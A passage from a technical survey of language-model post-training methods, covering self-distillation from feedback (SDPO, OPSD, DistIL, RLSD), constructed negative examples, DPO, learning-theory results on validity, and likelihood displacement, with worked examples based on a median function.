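| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 ± 0.042 | +0.013 ± 0.112 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 ± 0.091 | +0.062 ± 0.028 |

SDPO's update was less aligned with ∇J than GRPO's on all three models, and on Qwen3-8B its alignment was negative. The measurement covers only the start of training, and for Qwen3-14B the uncertainty is too large to tell whether SDPO's update helps or harms.

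SDPO solved the noise problem. Its gradient was nearly identical in all four runs, while GRPO's varied a great deal. But a precise gradient can still be the gradient of the wrong objective. Adhinarta and colleagues prove that matching a teacher follows the policy gradient exactly if the teacher is the current policy with every correct output made more likely by the same factor. A model with a solution in its prompt evidently doesn't meet this condition.

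### Information the model will not have

A likely reason is that the self-teacher's predictions depend on information the policy cannot have. The danger is greatest when the self-teacher sees a complete worked solution, as in a closely related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with OPSD and found that it began to cite a solution it had not been given. In one answer it wrote that "the reference solution says" no, contradicting its own calculation, and then started again. Such leaks became more frequent throughout 100 training steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 and then fell.

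Yang and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss at each token into two parts:

OPSD loss = avoidable loss + I(Y; R | X)

Here Y is the next token, R is the worked solution, and X is the problem together with the text so far. The last term is the mutual information, which measures how much R reveals about Y beyond what X already does. Training can't remove this term as long as the policy doesn't see R.

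For example, suppose half of the worked solutions to a certain kind of problem begin with an equation and half with a diagram. The self-teacher is given the solution, so it predicts the opening with certainty. Without the solution, the policy can at best give each opening a probability of one half, which leaves a loss of 1 bit. Over many solutions, the updates towards equations and towards diagrams cancel out. But each training problem usually comes with a single solution, so the policy can reduce the loss further only by memorising which opening belongs to which problem.

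Seeing the solution also changes the tone of the self-teacher's predictions. A model that already has the answer doesn't need words such as "wait" and "maybe", so training makes the policy less likely to use them, although they often mark the points where it would catch a mistake. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, cites measurements by Kaur and colleagues in which this kind of training reduced the accuracy of models that reason at length by up to 17 per cent of its starting value. It also cites a Qwen3-8B experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which pass@1 rose from 71.9 to 73.4 per cent, but pass@16 fell from 83.6 to 78.5 per cent.

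Hübotter and colleagues present shorter reasoning as an advantage of SDPO, whose answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. They compare two answers to a multiple-choice chemistry question. GRPO's answer is 5,549 tokens long, contains "Wait" 25 times and ends with the wrong option, while SDPO's is correct and only 764 tokens long. But SDPO's answer bases its choice on the claim that such values typically lie between 2 and 3, which is closer to an educated guess than a calculation. Such short reasoning may work well on multiple-choice questions but badly on problems that need a long search.

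### What a worked solution adds

The most direct test of OPSD is to remove the solution from the self-teacher's prompt. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with its thinking mode off, and varied both the self-teacher's thinking mode and the solution in its prompt. The table gives the policy's average percentage accuracy on three competitions, also with thinking off. Before training, the policy scored 19.3 per cent.

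| Solution in the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher's thinking on | Self-teacher's thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| The solution to another problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |
| None | 44.6 | 20.4 |

The gains came from the thinking mode. The right solution helped no more than an irrelevant one, and leaving it out gave the best result. In effect, the policy learned to reason at length even with its thinking mode off.

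Qiu and Agarwal (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, a separate audit of three Qwen3 models. They then looked for the point at which the solution stops being useful. On problems that a model had failed in 12 attempts, giving the self-teacher the solution raised accuracy from at most 3 per cent to between 41 and 64 per cent. The solution also helped the self-teacher recover when it continued from a flawed start.

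But when Qiu and Agarwal asked the self-teacher whether a partial solution was correct so far, it flagged only 13 to 25.5 per cent of those that contained an error. Apparently it could reach the right answer by following the worked solution without detecting the policy's mistake. SDPO and OPSD both assign credit using the differences between the self-teacher's token probabilities and the policy's, but these differences were not consistently larger on wrong rollouts than on correct ones.

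Finally, Qiu and Agarwal trained two of the models directly on verified corrections, starting from the point of the error. The models learned to predict the corrections but did not reliably make them when writing freely. This last test is weak because it had at most 25 held-out questions and the models already solved about 90 per cent of them. The audit also used only worked solutions, never error messages, so it is stronger evidence against OPSD than against feedback from a failed test.

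### Guarantees for following a better teacher

One reply is that the methods use the wrong loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026), by a different team from the one behind VeriGate, shows that SDPO's loss can make a policy worse even when the self-teacher is better than the policy. Suppose three outputs are possible, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The table compares one small step on SDPO's original KL loss with one on the paper's own loss, starting from invented probabilities. Both are natural gradient steps, which measure size by the change in the probabilities.

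| | Excellent (reward 1) | Mediocre (reward 0.5) | Bad (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Self-teacher | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.505 |
| Policy after SDPO's step | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Policy after the new step | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The self-teacher assigns the mediocre output a probability of only 0.01, compared with the policy's 0.60, so that output has a large negative advantage of log(0.01/0.60), or about −4.1. SDPO's step sharply lowers the policy's probability of producing the mediocre output, and much of that probability moves to the bad output. The policy's average reward falls, even though the self-teacher's average is higher than the policy's.

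DistIL minimises the cross-entropy −Σ π_T(v) log π(v) at each position, where π_T is the self-teacher. To first order, a small natural gradient step on this loss moves the policy straight towards the self-teacher, and the average reward rises by the step size times the self-teacher's average reward minus the policy's. The proof assumes that the network can represent a move in that direction and that the step doesn't change which partial outputs the policy reaches.

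DistIL also changes how early tokens get credit. SDPO compares the policy with the self-teacher at each position separately, without accounting for how an early token determines which later positions the policy reaches. DistIL adds a term that passes later differences back to the earlier tokens that led to them. Another theorem connects DistIL's loss to the logarithmic objective of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. For a correctness reward, lowering the loss on complete outputs raises a lower bound on p_T log p, where p and p_T are the success rates of the policy and the self-teacher. Agrawal and colleagues expect this to improve pass@k as well as pass@1.

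On science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.1 per cent with DistIL, 73.0 with SDPO and 71.1 with the better version of GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, the three methods scored 48.2, 46.7 and 40.5 per cent, but this experiment followed SDPO's procedure and so tested the policy on its training problems. The guarantee also concerns only reward on the training prompts, so it doesn't cover performance on new problems.

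The mathematics experiment is a better test. Agrawal and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 738 very hard problems, with worked solutions as feedback, and tested them on other competitions. GRPO left the models unchanged because they never solved a training problem. DistIL came first on most measures. On AIME 2025, it beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points with the 8-billion-parameter one.

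### Letting the verifier set the direction

Yang and colleagues prefer to limit what the self-teacher can do. In their method, RLSD, the verified reward alone decides whether a rollout becomes more or less likely, and the self-teacher only adjusts how much each token contributes. Let A be the ordinary GRPO advantage and let P_T and P be a sampled token's probabilities with and without the extra information. The token's weight is

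w = P_T / P if A is positive, and w = P / P_T if A is negative

A token that the extra information makes less likely is therefore penalized more in a wrong rollout and rewarded less in a correct one. Because w is always positive, it cannot turn a penalty into a reward. RLSD limits w to between 0.8 and 1.2, then averages it with a weight of 1.

Suppose one of the eight median programs had passed, giving the crashing one an advantage of −0.38. With the probabilities used earlier, the token that skips the check for an empty list has w = 90/30 = 3. RLSD cuts this to 1.2, and averaging reduces it to 1.1, so the token's advantage becomes −0.42. The advantage of the token `/` stays at −0.38. The update doesn't directly change the probability of the word `if`, which the policy didn't write.

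Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input. Average accuracy on five benchmarks, in per cent, was as follows.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5 |
| OPSD | 52.5 |
| SDPO | 52.7 |
| GRPO and OPSD combined | 52.9 |
| GRPO | 53.9 |
| RLSD | 56.2 |

RLSD came out ahead although its self-teacher saw only the final answer. The size of the gain is surprising because the self-teacher can change a token's advantage by at most 10 per cent, and its influence shrinks to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. RLSD also loses the main benefit of written feedback when success is rare, which is the ability to learn from a group in which every rollout fails. In such a group A is zero, and multiplying it by a weight still gives zero.

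*DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the self-teacher as a target but follows it less closely where its predictions differ sharply from the policy's, on the grounds that such differences probably reflect leaked information. On science questions, the method beat SDPO and GRPO and kept the policy's outputs more varied. On GPQA, which was not in the training data, SDPO's performance gradually declined during training, while DemoPSD's held up well. However, a sharp difference can also be the correction itself. In the median program, for example, the feedback changes the probabilities most where the check for an empty list is missing.

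Another method, Purified OPSD, tries to measure the leak directly by computing what a model would predict from the solution without the problem. It then reduces that part of the self-teacher's signal. In Qiu and Agarwal's tests with thinking on, it finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained Qwen3 models, while standard OPSD finished 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. Worked solutions can therefore improve a model, but the gain is small even after this correction.

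### Which feedback helps

Robert and Qader propose as a rule that feedback helps if the policy could work out the same information for itself when it is in use. A programmer can foresee from the task description that the input might be an empty list, but has no way to foresee which of several valid methods a reference solution uses. The table summarises their comparison of kinds of feedback, mostly in mathematics.

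| Feedback | Could the policy work it out? | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | No | None, or harmful |
| Worked solution | No | Harmful for models that reason at length |
| First half of a solution | Partly | Fewer shortcuts |
| Hints or a plan | Yes | Higher accuracy, with a larger model as teacher |
| Critique that rewrites only the wrong steps | Yes | Higher accuracy |
| Rubric | Yes | More varied answers, little gain in accuracy |
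| Error output from running a program | Yes | Higher accuracy |

They caution that the evidence only partly supports this ranking, and that no study has compared all these kinds of feedback on the same models and benchmarks. The best direct comparison they cite is by Kara and Ersoy, who used a critic model that copied the correct steps of a failed solution word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Training on these critiques scored 5.3 points higher than training on worked solutions and 16.1 points higher than GRPO. A worked solution changed the self-teacher's predictions at every token, including correct ones, while the critique changed them mainly where the error was.

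The entry for error output is based on SDPO's lead of 48.8 to 41.2 per cent. After the review appeared, Adhinarta and colleagues showed that this lead does not extend to new problems. Their experiment doesn't settle whether error output helps, because SDPO's self-teacher also saw a passing program whenever the group contained one. The nine very hard problems remain SDPO's best evidence for error messages. The aim there was to solve one particular problem at a time, so the gains didn't need to carry over to others.

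## The case for constructing wrong examples on purpose

Error messages and worked solutions help a policy learn from errors it has just made, but its less common errors rarely appear in its samples. If it leaves out the sorting step in one of every 1,000 programs it writes to compute a median, a group of eight rollouts has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing that bug. The bug may still become common on other prompts or later in training. And when a policy rarely succeeds, its failures often combine several faults, so a penalty doesn't isolate any of them. Some researchers therefore train on constructed negatives, which are wrong outputs that they make or select on purpose.

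### Altering correct sequences

A simple way to construct a negative is to damage a correct example. Smith and Eisner (2005), in *Contrastive Estimation*, did this to train a model that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, using text without labels and a dictionary of each word's possible labels. For each sentence x they defined a neighbourhood N(x), which contains x and altered versions of it. They then maximised

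p(x | N(x)) = p(x) / Σ p(x′), summed over all x′ in N(x)

Ordinary likelihood training can shift probability to x from any other sentence, whereas this objective shifts it only from the neighbours of x, so the choice of neighbours affects what the model learns. The table gives the percentage of ambiguous words that the model labelled correctly after training on 96,000 words.

| Altered versions in the neighbourhood | Accuracy |
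|---|---|
| Every sequence of the same length | 78.9 |
| One word deleted, or two adjacent words swapped | 75.2 |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 74.7 |
| One word deleted | 59.9 |
| One run of adjacent words deleted | 57.3 |
| No neighbourhood (standard likelihood training) | 60.9 |

Deleting words failed as a way to make negative examples because the result is often still a good sentence. Smith and Eisner's example, "Natural language is a delicate thing", stays good without "natural" or "delicate", but swapping any two adjacent words breaks it. Using every sequence of the same length as negatives worked best, so a small, carefully chosen set was not essential.

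The same method works on programs. Here is a correct median function:

```
def median(xs):
    if not xs:
        return None
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    m = n // 2
    if n % 2:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Delete the check for an empty list | Crashes on an empty list |
| Replace `sorted(xs)` with `xs` | Wrong for most unsorted lists |
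| Replace `/` with `//` in the last line | Wrong when two whole middle values have an odd sum |
| Swap `s[m - 1]` and `s[m]` in the last line | None; the program is still correct |

Each of the first three changes produces a negative with one known fault. The last produces a false negative, and penalising it would discourage a correct program. A developer can filter out false negatives by discarding programs that pass the tests, but with a weak test suite this also removes useful negatives. For example, if every test list is already in order, the program that doesn't sort will pass and the filter will discard it.

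Small edits also miss errors that are far from any correct solution. A program that computes the mean instead of the median uses the wrong method, and changing one token of a correct program will not reproduce that mistake. Making small edits also requires a correct program to start from, which may be hard to find on the tasks where success is rarest.

### Noise and discriminators

Negatives can also come from a source that knows nothing about the task. In noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, a model learns to distinguish real data from samples of a fixed noise distribution q. With one noise sample for each real example, the model's estimate that x is real is

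h(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Differentiating the loss shows that a noise sample pushes log p(x) down with strength h(x). Suppose the noise consists of random characters, and the model already assigns a string a billionth of the probability that the noise distribution assigns it. The strength is then about 10⁻⁹, and the sample barely changes the model. Noise that resembles real programs gives a stronger push, but it is also more likely to include programs that work.

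SeqGAN (Lantao Yu and colleagues, 2017) replaced the fixed noise with the generator's own output. A second network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish human-written sequences from generated ones. The generator's reward was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sequence was human-written. The negatives became harder as the generator improved, but the discriminator judged only whether a sequence resembled the training data, so it could reject a correct program in an unusual style and accept a buggy one in a familiar style. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) point out in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* that generators trained against a discriminator still learn from positive examples alone, so they have the same limits as any model trained without a check on validity.

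### Pairs of better and worse answers

A developer can also pair a constructed negative with a correct answer and train on the pair with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a better answer y⁺ and a worse one y⁻ to the same prompt, DPO's loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Here π_ref is the model before this training, β sets the scale, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the whole expression inside σ. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Its gradient with respect to each log-probability has magnitude β σ(−z), which is β/2 at the start and shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens.

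Near-identical pairs focus this loss on the error. Tokens before the first difference have the same context in both programs, so their contributions to the two log-probabilities cancel. If the worse median program has `//` instead of `/`, only the operator and the few tokens after it contribute. If it lacks the check for an empty list, the programs diverge near the start, and every later line still contributes because its context differs.

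Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, applied this idea to mathematics. They found that about 75 per cent of Qwen2-7B's errors were slips within a step, such as miscalculations, wrong substitutions and omitted terms. Their method, RISE, samples five solutions per problem and picks a correct one and an incorrect one. The same model then edits steps of the correct solution, changing about ten tokens in each to introduce a chosen kind of slip. RISE trains the model with DPO on the edited steps and on the original pair of solutions. DPO can also make the better answer less likely, so RISE adds an imitation loss when this happens.

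The table gives accuracy in per cent. Step-DPO, an earlier method, trains on pairs of single steps and relies on GPT-4 to annotate them.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | None | 85.4 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | Step-DPO | 88.5 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | RISE | 88.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | None | 93.1 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | Step-DPO | 94.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | RISE | 94.0 | 69.8 |

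RISE helped the smaller model most. On the 2024 AIME, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 4 of 30 problems both before and after training. Xu and colleagues suggest that its failures there did not come from the kind of small slips that RISE constructs.

Selecting negatives from the model's own samples keeps the errors realistic but limits them to ones the model already makes. For example, *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) uses a verifier to pick solutions that resemble correct reasoning but contain a decisive flaw.

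### What a learner gains from checking validity

Learning theory helps to explain why positive examples may not be enough. Hanneke and colleagues imagine a model trained on children's poems and mathematics papers. Without negative feedback, it may never learn that its imitation papers contain invalid proofs. They judge a model by two measures:

- **Coverage** depends on how much probability the model gives to new examples from the true distribution. They measure it with a loss that falls as this probability rises.
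- **Validity** is the probability that an output sampled from the model is valid.

The learner receives valid examples and can also use validity queries to check whether particular outputs are valid. Its loss must be within ε₁ of that of the best fully valid model in a class Q, and it may produce invalid outputs with probability at most ε₂.

If the learner has to return a member of Q, it may need exponentially many queries. For example, suppose every model in Q outputs 0 half the time and a positive number unique to that model the other half. The examples are all 0, and only one positive number is valid. The learner can find that number only by trying the positive numbers one at a time. If it is allowed to return a model outside Q, it can return one that always outputs 0.

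Hanneke and colleagues' general algorithm uses this freedom:

1. Find the model in Q that fits the valid examples best while giving no probability to any output known to be invalid.
2. Sample outputs from that model and query each one.
3. Return the model if no sample is invalid. Otherwise, add the invalid samples to the list and repeat.

If no model passes after a set number of rounds, the algorithm picks one of the models at random and keeps an output only if a model from a later round could also produce it. It replaces every other output with a known valid one. The algorithm makes on the order of M² log|Q| / (ε₁² ε₂) queries, where M is the largest possible loss.

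This result supports checking outputs more than it supports constructing wrong examples, since every negative in the algorithm is sampled from its current model. But the algorithm can replace the whole model after each round, while a policy trained by gradients changes gradually and may take a long time to produce a rare error.

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, identify easier cases. If Q contains the true distribution, fitting enough valid examples by maximum likelihood guarantees high validity without any queries. If the set of valid outputs belongs to a class with VC dimension D, about D/ε₂ queries are often enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. The VC dimension is the largest number of outputs that the class can label valid or invalid in every possible combination. But this bound assumes that models with a low loss already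 produce valid outputs at least some fixed share of the time, which is doubtful on tasks where success is rare.

### Generation in the limit

Another branch of theory studies whether a learner can ever stop making errors. In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced a model in which a learner is given a list of candidate languages and an endless stream of strings from one of them. The learner must eventually produce only new, valid strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible for every countable list of infinite languages.

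Producing the full range of valid strings is much harder than producing only some of them. Suppose the valid strings are either all whole numbers or all whole numbers except one. A learner that sees only valid numbers can never tell whether a number it hasn't seen is invalid or just hasn't appeared yet. It can avoid errors by naming ever larger numbers, which eventually takes it past any invalid one, but it then leaves out most of the valid numbers. If the learner also saw invalid numbers labelled as such, any invalid number would eventually appear and the learner could exclude it.

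Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most collections of languages, a generator that produces one token at a time cannot achieve both validity and full breadth from valid examples alone. They also prove that with invalid examples as well, some algorithm achieves both for every countable collection. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) also finds that the trade-off between validity and breadth is inherent when the learner sees only valid examples.

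Incorrect examples make the same difference in detecting errors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that a detector trained only on correct statements cannot, for most collections, determine whether a model ever produces an incorrect one. Adding labelled incorrect statements makes detection possible for every countable collection.

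A limited number of queries can also reduce the number of examples needed. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, study finite collections of C languages. For one simple class, which they call partially ordered languages, about

a^(C(s − 1) + 1)

examples are always enough, where a is the number of symbols in the alphabet and s is the largest number of states in the machines that recognise the languages. In favourable cases, f queries replace C with C − f. With two symbols, four states and five languages, two queries lower the bound from 65,536 examples to 1,024.

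It also matters whether the examples are labelled. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers pairs of one valid and one invalid string when the learner isn't told which is which. If the valid strings are either the even or the odd numbers, the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on fit both possibilities, although a single example known to be valid would settle the question. DPO avoids this ambiguity because its pairs show which answer is better. But unlabelled pairs can also help. If the valid strings are all the whole numbers except one, every correct pair contains the excluded number, so the learner can identify it even if a finite number of pairs are wrong.

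These theorems show that invalid examples contain information that valid ones lack, but not that constructed errors are better than labelled samples from the policy. The results that hold only "in the limit" also put no bound on how long success takes.

### Injected errors and a model's own errors

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether a model that learns to correct constructed errors can also correct natural ones. They inserted mistakes into a fifth of their step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. They followed each mistake with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They computed the loss on that phrase and the correct step, but not on the mistake.

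The constructed errors closely matched the natural ones. Wu and colleagues collected 100 faulty multiplication solutions from versions of the models trained only on correct solutions. For each, they constructed 10,000 errors at the step where the solution first went wrong. Depending on the model, between 95.3 and 99.0 per cent of the natural errors appeared exactly among the constructed ones.

Even so, the models often failed to recognise natural errors. The table gives the share they recognised, in per cent.

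| Model and task | Injected errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94 | 8 |

On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99 per cent of injected errors but only 40 per cent of natural ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed, it repeated the mistake. Training on injected errors improved final accuracy little or not at all on multiplication, but raised it by roughly 10 points on Sudoku for two of the three models.

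Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to context. An injected error lands at a randomly chosen step, while a natural one occurs where the model already assigns the wrong result a high probability. Counting which errors appear in the training data therefore overstates how well the data prepares a model for them. The experiment doesn't refute RISE, however, because Wu and colleagues trained models to recover from errors and never penalised the errors.

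### Searching for outputs that a judge gets wrong

A search can also target errors in the reward, as in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), which looks for good answers that a reward model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high. To find the underrated answers, the paper's method, REFORM, starts with a policy that normally writes good answers. At each position it considers only the most likely next tokens and favours the one that gives the partial answer the lowest reward, with an adjustment for fluency. To find the overrated answers, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that lead to high rewards.

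Pathmanathan and Huang ran this search on the 5 per cent of training pairs with the lowest loss. They kept the variants that the reward model ranked wrongly, paired them with the original answers in the correct order, and retrained the reward model. The new model was on average more robust to changes such as padding, repetition and misspelt harmful words, and about as accurate as before on ordinary test pairs.

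This search finds failures that human designers may not think of, but it misses errors that neither policy is likely to write. It also relies on a good policy's answer staying good while the search lowers that answer's score. Pathmanathan and Huang used two other language models to check whether the answers stayed good, but they retrained on the variants without new human labels.

### Different routes to the same wrong answer

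A list of wrong answers can hide gaps in coverage, because several misunderstandings can lead to the same answer. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to generate these different misunderstandings for simulated school pupils. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a mathematics problem and a pupil's wrong answer, and asked for 12 explanations of how the pupil might have reached it.

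Some explanations solved the problem correctly and then forced the wrong answer, a fault that Ikram and colleagues call "correct-then-fudge". In one problem, the model correctly worked out that a package contained 10 spoons, then subtracted 6 just to match the pupil's answer of 4. Using this explanation as a training negative would penalise the sound derivation along with an error that no one would naturally make.

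Ikram and colleagues filtered 26,584 explanations in three ways. A judge model gave 23.8 per cent the lowest score for realism, meaning that the reasoning was forced or incoherent. A second model was given each explanation without its final answer to continue, and it reached the intended wrong answer for only 42.9 per cent. The judge then removed explanations that repeated the same misunderstanding. This left 3,453 explanations for 1,848 questions, an average of 1.87 each, and almost half of the questions had only one.

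The second filter probably rejected some good explanations too. On a separate test set of flawed pupil reasoning, the filter's model recovered the intended wrong answer in only 70.2 per cent of cases. A stronger model would not easily fix this. When told to continue the flawed reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 still gave the correct answer in 70.4 per cent of cases.

### Measuring preference against every error

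A model may assign a correct answer a higher probability than one constructed error, yet assign some other error a higher probability still. Suppose instead that it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among 12 errors. It is wrong half the time, even though the correct answer is 12 times as likely as any single error.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured this effect in March 2026. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a random error. Because a program generated the errors, he could list every error it might have produced, an average of 12 per problem, and compute

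share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(error))

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50 per cent. The table shows the share both when the sum includes only the error in the training text and when it includes every possible error.

| Parameters | One error | All errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 65.5% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 76.0% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 80.3% | 44.1% |
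| 86 million | 77.6% | 59.0% |

Comparing the correct answer with only one error makes the largest model's preference for correct answers look three times as strong, at 27.6 points above chance instead of 9.0. For the three smaller models, the same comparison suggests a preference where the full count shows none. The smallest models' low scores are partly due to inaccuracy, since these models also assign probability to errors that never appeared in training.

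DPO on a single constructed negative can teach a policy to prefer `/` to `//` in a program that computes the median, while most of the policy's probability remains on programs with other bugs. A better test would add up the probabilities of many different faulty versions.

Krestnikov also replaced the random errors with a false rule applied consistently to every problem of a type. The correct answer's share was then between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent, so models of every size showed no preference for it. Random errors are the easiest to construct, but explicit negatives may be more necessary for consistent misconceptions.

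## Where probability goes when wrong outputs are pushed down

When training makes one wrong program less likely, other programs must become more likely, because the probabilities sum to one. The penalty helps if correct programs gain. But when wrong programs far outnumber correct ones, most of the probability may move to programs with a different bug. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and why.

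### The squeezing effect

Suppose the policy is again choosing an operator for the last line of the median program. Both `/` and `*` can lead to a correct program, but this time the most probable operator is `//`, which is wrong. The table gives each operator's probability, in per cent, before and after one penalty. The penalty is the logit update given earlier, with a step size of 1 and without the common factor π_y. It lowers the penalised token y's logit by 1 − π_y and raises the logit of every other token v by π_v.

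| Next token | Correct? | Before | After penalising `%` | After penalising `//` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `//` | No | 60.0 | 68.7 | 44.0 |
| `/` | Yes | 30.0 | 25.4 | 44.3 |
| `*` | Yes | 8.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| `%` | No | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Penalising `//`, the most likely operator, raises the combined probability of the two correct operators from 38 to about 54 per cent. Penalising `%`, which is just as wrong but rare, lowers it to about 31 per cent. `%` loses only 1.5 points, but `//` gains 8.7, mostly from the correct operators.

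Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a single softmax, the penalised output always loses probability and the most likely of the others always gains. For a small step of size η, the log-probability of any other output v changes by

η (π_v + π_y − S), where S = Σ π_w²

S is large when a few outputs hold most of the probability, and here it is 0.457. A penalty on `%` therefore raises only outputs with a probability above 0.437, and `//` is the only one. A penalty on `//` raises every other output, because the probability of `//` is 0.6, which exceeds S.

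*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in plain logistic regression, so it does not depend on a large network. *SPS* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning, where penalties on rare tokens shift probability to the dominant ones and make outputs less varied.

A policy that trains on its own rollouts has some protection. In the example, it samples `//` thirty times as often as `%`, so most penalties fall on `//`, the more likely error. Averaged over all possible samples, a small step against wrong outputs raises the success rate. The protection weakens when the sample is small and disappears when the wrong outputs come from a fixed dataset.

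### Likelihood displacement in DPO

Researchers first noticed the problem in DPO, which often trains on answers that people or other models wrote in advance. DPO's loss depends on the probability of the better answer only relative to that of the worse one. If the better answer's probability falls from 20 to 10 per cent and the worse one's from 10 to 1 per cent, the ratio between them rises from 2 to 10 and the loss falls, although 19 percentage points of probability have moved to other answers.

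Ren and Sutherland trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs of answers and tracked where the probability went. The better answer, the worse one and rephrasings of both all became less likely. Meanwhile, the log-likelihood of the tokens that were already most likely rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data.

Their remedy was to train the model to imitate both answers before starting DPO. This makes the worse answer likely enough that penalising it has a weaker squeezing effect. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69 per cent of comparisons against those from the standard procedure when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60 per cent when Claude 3 was.

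Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the better answer's probability. It is benign if the probability goes to an equally good answer and catastrophic if it goes to a much worse one. In one experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more probable.

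This can happen because the network computes each word's logit as the dot product of the word's vector and the network's internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. Suppose one coordinate measures how negative a word is, with made-up values of 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is 2 − 3 = −1, so DPO lowers the state's value on this coordinate. Lowering it by 1 reduces the logit of "No" by 2 and that of "Never" by 3, but raises that of "Yes" by 2.

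Razin and colleagues found the same effect in safety training. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a test set fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Removing the pairs whose two answers produced the most similar internal states in the model prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an imitation loss. Negatives made by slightly editing a correct program may carry the same risk, because the two programs in each pair are very similar.

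Displacement remains a problem for DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found it severe for many preferred answers after one pass through the data and reduced it by changing the objective. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimiser instead.

### Correct answers that gain little under GRPO

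GRPO trains on fresh rollouts, so this problem should be milder. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. For each question, they sampled eight answers, kept the group only if it had both correct and incorrect ones, made a single GRPO update and measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answers. They restored the original parameters before the next question.

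On many questions, the correct answers gained very little likelihood, and for one 1.5-billion-parameter model they often lost likelihood. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalties on wrong answers, the correct answers usually gained much more, sometimes several times as much, though on some questions they gained less.

The smallest gains came on questions whose wrong answers were nearly right. One question asked how many prime numbers below 30 are odd. A wrong answer took the right approach and listed the other primes correctly, but left out 29 at the end, so it counted eight instead of nine. GRPO penalised every step of that answer, including the correct ones.

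A formula for the network's last layer shows why overlap matters. Penalising a token in a wrong answer changes the log-probability of a token in a correct answer by about

−η ⟨e⁺, e⁻⟩ ⟨h⁺, h⁻⟩

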